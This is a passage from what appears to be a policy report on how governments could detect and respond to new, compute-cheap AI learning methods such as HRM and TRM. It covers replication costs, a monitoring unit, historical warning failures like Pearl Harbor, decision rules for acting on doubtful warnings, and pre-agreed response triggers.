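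- **Altered copies.** Sapient had made up to 1,000 rotated, flipped or recoloured versions of each puzzle. About 300 were enough, but without such copies the system did much worse.

HRM trained on 960 puzzles, which could become nearly a million once the altered copies were included. The smaller number is a fair measure of how many puzzles people had to design, but the network practised on far more than 1,000 examples.

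HRM also had a serious limitation. Its input was a single grid and a label identifying the puzzle, without the puzzle's worked examples, and it learned during training what to do for each label. It therefore had to be retrained before it could solve a puzzle with a new label, whereas a person can solve a new puzzle of this kind immediately.

In October, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presented an even smaller system, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from a Samsung laboratory in Montreal. TRM has 7 million adjustable values. It keeps the question, its current answer and a set of working notes in memory. It updates the notes several times, then revises the answer, and can repeat this process for up to 16 rounds. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, better than several much larger language models. After training on 1,000 hard Sudokus, it solved 87% of 423,000 others, compared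 with 55% for HRM.

Jolicoeur-Martineau achieved this by removing most of what had made HRM sound revolutionary. TRM uses one network instead of two and needs no biological explanation. HRM's training relied on a mathematical shortcut that works if the calculation has settled into a stable state, which it probably hadn't. Dropping the shortcut raised TRM's Sudoku score from 56.5% to 87.4%.

TRM also had limitations. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested a public version that scored 40% when it took a vote across 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, but 29% with a single attempt. When given the wrong label for a puzzle, it scored zero. It also reached 94% of its final accuracy in its first reasoning step, so refining its answers further added little once it was trained.

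### What followed

Researchers soon improved on both systems. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) describes changes that raised HRM's Sudoku score from 54.5% to 96.9%. By November 2026, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) could cite about a dozen follow-up papers, enough for bibliometric software to detect a cluster. An official who waited for that cluster would have learned about HRM more than a year after the first checks.

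The most useful comparison is *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, September 2026), which retrained the main systems under similar conditions. An ordinary network that did not repeat its calculations scored 33.5% on ARC-AGI-1, not far below HRM's 40.3% and TRM's 44.6%. On Sudoku it scored only 18%, compared with TRM's 87%. Repeated calculation therefore helped much more on Sudoku than on the ARC puzzles that had made these systems famous. The team's own model, with 13.6 million adjustable values, reached 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers see such models as tools that a language model could use for narrow problems.

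Sapient had moved on to language by then. Its HRM-Text model has a billion adjustable values and took 46 hours to train on 16 chips, at a cost of about $1,472 (Wang, Liu and colleagues, *HRM-Text*, 2026). It did about as well as open models two to seven times its size that had used at least 96 times as much compute. Training took about 10²¹ operations, a hundredth of the EU guidelines' threshold for treating a model as general-purpose, and no existing compute rule would have drawn attention to it.

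Sapient Intelligence (2026) advertised the model as needing a thousandth of the training text that leading models use. On a broad knowledge test reported by Wang and colleagues, an ordinary transformer trained in the usual way on the same kind of data scored 40.6%. Training it only to predict answers, and letting it read each question as a whole, raised the score to 53.2%, and switching to Sapient's architecture raised it to 60.7%. Over three-fifths of the improvement therefore came from changes that work on an ordinary transformer, rather than from the new architecture. Some of the training data was also synthetic, so the results depended partly on other models.

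The two-module design may still have some value. Wang and colleagues found that a billion-parameter version of TRM was unstable in training, while their own design was stable. The finding comes from the company that invented HRM, and nobody has yet shown whether the advantage lasts in much larger models.

By the definition used here, neither HRM nor TRM is a new paradigm. Both use standard transformer parts and learn by correcting their mistakes on examples, and HRM-Text is a language model. In August 2025, officials should have put HRM on a watchlist and planned to look again if a later version could solve unfamiliar puzzles without retraining. They could have decided this within ten weeks of the paper's publication. The two official test runs cost about $350, and *The Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, one programmer's account of testing the public version, describes getting an ARC-AGI-1 score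 in about an hour.

Other signals would have added little. *What is Sapient Intelligence & Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM)?*, a newsletter article, reports that Sapient raised $22 million in January 2025, five months before the paper. That sum was too ordinary to attract attention. HRM was also an easy case because Sapient released the code. If it had published only the scores, officials would have had to ask for access or rebuild the system from the description.

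### What a working unit would need

A unit that did this regularly would mainly need money for experiments. If it checked 50 results a year, with 20 training runs per result at HRM-Text's price, the runs would cost about $1.5 million. If each check took a researcher six weeks, the unit would also need about seven researchers, which would cost roughly $1.75 million a year at $250,000 each.

A few results would merit a larger test. Because some methods improve more than others with scale, the unit could train both the new method and an ordinary transformer at one, ten and a hundred times HRM-Text's compute. Each comparison would cost about $330,000, and five would bring the total to roughly $5 million a year. If the new method's advantage grew across the three sizes, that would justify asking for more chips, though it would not settle whether the method worked at a frontier developer's scale.

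The researchers would also need to talk to inventors, since papers often leave out failed attempts and practical details. Regular visits to laboratories would make it easier for scientists to report a worry in confidence. A testbed with robots, some unusual chips and a closed practice network would let the unit examine systems that don't work with text. Its tests should include unfamiliar games, physical tasks and problems that measure how quickly a system learns from a few examples. The unit should replace the tests often and keep some secret.

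The OECD's AI Capability Indicators seem to be ready-made neutral measures. They compare AI with people on nine abilities, including language, vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence, and rate each on five levels. A brain-like system that could not read could still be rated on several of these scales. The technical report had 32 expert authors and 25 reviewers.

The indicators would give poor warning of a new paradigm, though. According to the OECD (2025), experts finalised the ratings in November 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o3, and the scales are still a trial version. The ratings also describe the best existing systems, so a method that learned quickly but remained behind language models would not change them. The OECD (2026) has matched the indicators to occupations to show which jobs AI might affect. A monitoring unit could use the nine abilities as a checklist to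 make sure its own tests don't all measure language and reasoning.

Whittlestone and Clark warn that a government might create a "measurement body" with no connection to decision-makers. They recommend starting with small projects that answer questions officials have already asked. For example, defence officials might want to know whether any new method could help somebody break into computer networks, and the body could begin with results relevant to that question.

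### Objections to wider monitoring

Five million dollars a year is a small sum for a national government. The Ada Lovelace Institute puts the budgets of Britain's main ombudsman schemes, which handle complaints about services such as housing and pensions, between the low tens of millions of pounds and £250 million. The use of skilled staff is a more serious concern than the money, because anyone who can analyze an unfamiliar learning method could instead be testing the leading language models, whose dangers are better established. A government with only ten such people should probably keep most of them on language models and assign two or three to everything else, who would check perhaps 15 or 20 results a year.

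A second worry is that governments would spy on universities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted officials to study products that any customer could buy, without access to companies' secrets. A similar rule for universities would let officials read whatever is public and ask for anything else. Watching for scientists who change jobs or stop publishing is more intrusive because it requires lists of names. Scientists born abroad might reasonably fear that being listed would affect their visas. If they published less or avoided officials, the government would lose its two best sources of information on small-scale methods. Governments would do better to track research groups and topics, keep no files on individuals, and bar immigration and police authorities from using the data.

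Monitoring could also speed up the development it is meant to detect. The Ada Lovelace Institute discusses information hazards, true information that causes harm when it spreads. A government could create one by announcing that a neglected method works, because rival developers would no longer have to find that out themselves. Contests carry a similar risk. ARC Prize gave TRM's inventor $50,000, and paper entries for its prizes rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025. That growth suits an organisation that wants to encourage open research, but a government worried about cheap and powerful learning methods should hesitate to offer prizes for them.

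Official secrecy would achieve nothing for a result as famous as HRM. For an obscure result, the unit could keep its watchlist private and replicate many results at once, so that requesting a researcher's code would reveal little about what officials thought of the work. But a unit that published nothing would have to find its own mistakes. Outsiders refined ARC Prize's findings about HRM because they could read its analysis and run its code. The unit could still get some outside scrutiny by publishing its methods and negative results, and by showing the few alarming results to a small group of outside scientists.

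## Would a warning be believed and acted on in time?

A monitoring unit that found a dangerous new method would still have to convince someone with the power to act. Governments have often had the evidence they needed and not acted on it. The best-studied case is Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

### Signals among noise

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained why the attack still came as a surprise. Several agencies each held part of the evidence, and nobody at the centre put it together. Bureaucracy slowed some reports, and secrecy rules kept others from people who could have used them. The reports that did get through were hard to pick out from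 noise, meaning information that was irrelevant or pointed to something else, such as a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia.

Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, quote Roberta Wohlstetter's conclusion that officials had enough relevant materials before Pearl Harbor but also "a plethora of irrelevant ones". Messages that now look like unmistakable warnings were ambiguous in 1941, and good evidence supported every wrong interpretation. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, calculate that the Japanese fleet's radio silence also carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time.

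In the foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the greater danger was "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". In AI, the familiar danger is a more capable language model. A note about an unusual learning method would reach a minister's office among dozens of reports on language models, most of them more urgent that week. Schelling also observed that people can't rise to an occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, and by then it is usually too late (SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

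### Why warned leaders are still surprised

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, applies this history to technology. It defines a strategic surprise by its effect on decision-makers, so a surprise can still happen after an intelligence service gives an accurate warning. The warning may come too early, concern something that seems improbable, or compete with a crisis already under way. Leaders may also ignore it because it doesn't fit their agenda. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts detected the Communist build-up in Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the Tet holiday.

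Langan Riekhof and Lin think a new technology's emergence is now less likely to cause surprise than its unexpected uses, because papers, patents and commercial activity give ample notice. That is reasonable as long as researchers keep publishing. But DeepSeek's success surprised policymakers even though the company published its research. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute this partly to a lack of regular contact between officials and researchers.

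They also argue that reviews after a surprise focus on what intelligence agencies missed, which lets policymakers avoid blame for warnings they ignored. Reviews should ask why nobody heeded the warning or made a contingency plan, and what harm resulted. This would be easier if each government kept a record of every serious warning about AI, who received it and what they replied.

Leaders can also believe warnings too readily. In a 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had continued its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, troops found no such programme. A reform that only made ministers more willing to believe warnings would produce more mistakes of this kind, so ministers also need a way to test the warnings they receive.

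### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that the evidence will not become undeniable before it is too late, though ministers might reasonably hope it would. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time, and in five of eight groups of three real students, nobody responded.

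Yudkowsky thinks people ignore signs of fire more because they fear looking foolish than because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. He expects no equivalent for general AI, because experts can dispute every sign short of the finished system. If a computer wins at chess, for example, they can conclude that chess was easier than they had thought.

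Outsiders also cannot rely on experts to agree as a breakthrough approaches. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, then helped build the first aeroplane two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Progress depends on what the best-informed team knows, while everyone else judges by how hard the problem looks to them. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years, and after a silence only two of them answered.

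Grace (2021), in *Beyond Fire Alarms*, accepts that embarrassment discourages caution but doubts that people need a single decisive event to overcome it. Concern usually grows in steps. Somebody mentions a smell of smoke, another person agrees, and a third goes to look. The response to ozone depletion developed similarly. A few worried scientists investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed.

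Real alarms also work less well than Yudkowsky supposes. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a smoke alarm was ringing. In another film, people mostly waited through the alarm until a fire warden told them to leave. These films are closer to anecdotes than to controlled studies, but they support Grace's more useful point that people build alarms. Somebody decides in advance, when being cautious isn't embarrassing, what will set off an alarm and what everyone must then do.

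### What has happened since 2022

The public response to AI since ChatGPT supports parts of both arguments. Yudkowsky was right that experts would keep disagreeing. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI has passed one proposed milestone after another, including chess, Go and creating art, without general agreement that human-level AI was near. Yudkowsky also predicted that sceptics would point out that AI could not write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, but LeCun still considers language models a dead end.

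Grace was right that governments could act despite such disagreement, as they did with the testing institutes, the European reporting duties and the White House accord. No single event settled the argument for everyone, though ChatGPT came closest, because anyone could try it and a worried official could point to it instead of relying on personal judgement. These measures show that concern can build without a fire alarm, but because many of them are voluntary, they don't show that it builds fast enough.

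Existing concern about AI would make a warning about a new paradigm somewhat easier to believe, because an official no longer has to persuade ministers that AI can be dangerous, only that a particular method might be. But most people became concerned about AI by using a product or reading about one, and they can't try a method that exists only in a laboratory.

### Why a new paradigm would be hard to believe in

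The first systems of a new paradigm would probably look poor beside today's heavily tuned ones, as CETaS warned, but better tools could soon improve them. Yudkowsky asked how long it took before one computer science student could do in a week anything the whole research community could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years.

Inventors also have reasons to exaggerate, since they need money, staff and attention. Langan Riekhof and Lin compare two claims that contradicted accepted science. Reports of cold fusion, a supposed way of getting nuclear energy without extreme heat, did not hold up. The 1982 discovery of prions, infectious agents that contain no DNA or RNA, also met resistance, but it was correct and eventually forced changes in food and blood safety. Officials could not have told the two claims apart at first by how strange they sounded or how many scientists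 objected. They would have had to wait for other laboratories to test them.

The people best qualified to judge a new method have often built their careers on a rival one. Their opinions are still useful if officials allow for this. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the new methods brought to officials work as claimed. Experts in rival methods dismiss 95% of the failures, but also 70% of the successes. After such an expert dismisses a method, the chance that it works is

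(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 3.7%

which is hardly lower than before. If the expert endorses it instead, the chance rises to 24%. So a rival's praise deserves far more attention than a rival's criticism, and an inventor's praise, which every method receives, should not change an official's mind at all.

Repeated false alarms make it less likely that a warning will be believed and acted on in time. A minister who has received twenty briefings about harmless methods may not read the next one. The unit should therefore deal with most reports itself and send ministers only those that have passed several tests.

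### When is it worth looking?

A simple rule can decide whether a doubtful report deserves attention. Officials should investigate if

chance that the warning is right × loss that early action could avoid > cost of looking

Suppose a method has a one-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous, and acting early would avoid a $10 billion loss. The left-hand side is then $10 million. In the table below, the costs of the checks come from the earlier estimates for specialists' time and small experiments, but the cost of a restriction is invented.

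| Action | Cost | Chance of danger needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist reads the paper for two days | $2,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| Researchers reproduce the main result | $60,000 | About 1 in 170,000 |
| Researchers test it at three sizes | $330,000 | About 1 in 30,000 |
| The government restricts the method for a year | $1 billion | 1 in 10 |

At one in 1,000, every check is easily worth its cost, while the restriction would need a chance 100 times as high.

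The table somewhat overstates the value of the checks, because a check avoids a loss only if it changes what the government does. Suppose a dangerous method has an 80% chance of passing the reproduction check and a harmless one has a 5% chance. A pass raises the chance that the method is dangerous from 0.1% to 1.6%. That is still far too low to justify a restriction, but it is high enough to justify the larger test. If the larger test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first check's, a second pass raises the chance to 20%, which is high enough to justify the restriction.

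For each method that starts with a one-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous, this procedure avoids an average loss of $6.4 million. Restrictions cost an average of $3.1 million, mostly for harmless methods, and the tests cost less than $0.1 million. The government's average net gain is about $3.2 million. Restricting the method immediately would lose it an average of $990 million.

The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If early action could prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe, even a one in 10,000 chance of it would justify restricting the method before testing it. The government would also have to restrict every other method that looked as dangerous, perhaps a thousand at once. The most doubtful assumption is that the loss is avoidable, because a national restriction would prevent very little of it if researchers in other countries carried on. Cheap checks are justified whether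 the loss is $10 billion or $10 trillion, but whether early restrictions are justified depends on the size of the avoidable loss, which nobody can estimate well.

The rule also leaves out time. Blum and Paté-Cornell propose a fuller version for military warnings, in which an analyst repeatedly estimates how far a crisis has advanced and how soon it could arrive, then either issues an alert or waits for better evidence. Officials have already planned a response for each alert level, and each response needs a minimum amount of time. Slow measures must therefore begin while the evidence is still weak. For a new AI method, officials could draft legal powers while laboratory tests were still running, then drop the draft if the method failed.

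### What early epidemic warnings achieved

Health authorities have long run the kind of permanent warning system that AI lacks. Specialist teams search news, clinic reports and laboratory results for signs of outbreaks and often find them early. On 30 December 2019 ProMED, an infectious disease alert service, published a notice about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from the city the next day. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency a month later, and Britain ordered its first lockdown on 23 March, twelve weeks after the notice.

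Taiwan had set up a command centre after the SARS epidemic of 2003, so when Covid arrived its officials already knew who was in charge and what to do. Britain had plans too, but they were for influenza. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid. Governments that prepare only for dangerous language models could be similarly unprepared for a different kind of AI.

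Acting on an early warning can also go wrong. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu killed an American soldier, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. It stopped the vaccinations when some recipients developed a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Officials had decided to use the vaccine at the same time as they decided to make it, when they could have stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread.

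These few famous cases are not a fair sample of epidemic warnings. Epidemiologists also have an easier task than people watching for a new AI paradigm, because they know what an outbreak looks like and can count cases, sometimes seeing within weeks how fast the number doubles. Even so, an early alert led to early action mainly where a government had already decided how to respond.

### How to respond faster

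Governments could decide beforehand by agreeing on triggers. Frontier developers have adopted voluntary "if-then commitments" to take a particular safety measure if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to make similar commitments, but warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block action. Developers' published thresholds already differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to check them.

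A government could reduce this problem by having triggers automatically require only modest actions. For example, if two independent teams confirmed that a method learned several unrelated tasks from a hundredth of the usual data, officials would have to begin a larger test within two weeks. Ministers would still decide on restrictions case by case. This kind of trigger would miss a method with a different advantage, so officials would also need the freedom to investigate when no trigger had been met.

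Warnings also need a named recipient. Grace suggests giving someone a role like a fire warden's, with authority agreed in advance. In government, this could be a senior official who must answer every serious warning in writing by a set date. Langan Riekhof and Lin also propose a permanent devil's advocate among policymakers to argue that they should prepare for events that seem unlikely. Colleagues may learn to ignore someone whose job is to disagree, but requiring written replies would at least leave a record.

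Exercises show whether these arrangements work. Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining that a crisis happened today and asking who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers it would need. Existing proposals tend to assume large computers. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, includes knowing where major data centres are and being able to shut one down quickly among the things officials might need. In an exercise featuring a dangerous system running on ten ordinary chips, officials would find that neither helped much.

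Some preparations would be useful whatever the paradigm. Mengesha and colleagues looked for them by rating government capabilities against scenarios involving biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and concentration of power. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. But when the team counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions helped in 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system helped in 32%. These results suggest that good coordination is worth having early but can't replace the power to stop a crisis. The ranking is tentative, because the team rated only 13 of 65 possible capabilities, each at most twice.

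Official planning rules can delay such preparations. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away. In the invented timeline at the start, the method becomes dangerous in month 54, so the assessment would exclude it until month 30, when its inventors first demonstrate it.

The next table estimates what all this preparation might save in that example. The shorter times are also invented.

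| Stage of the response | Unprepared | Prepared | What saves time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the warning | 3 months | 2 months | A standing unit that already knows the researchers |
| Deciding what to do | 6 months | 2 months | Triggers, a named recipient and exercises |
| Putting a measure into effect | 9 months | 5 months | Powers drafted in advance |
| Total | 18 months | 9 months | |

Suppose a method has a 3% chance each month of becoming dangerous, starting when the warning arrives. The chance that it becomes dangerous before the government finishes responding is 42% if the response takes 18 months (1 − 0.97¹⁸) and 24% if it takes nine. Most of the nine months saved would come from the steps after the warning has been checked, so a government that spent its whole budget on better detection would not save that time.
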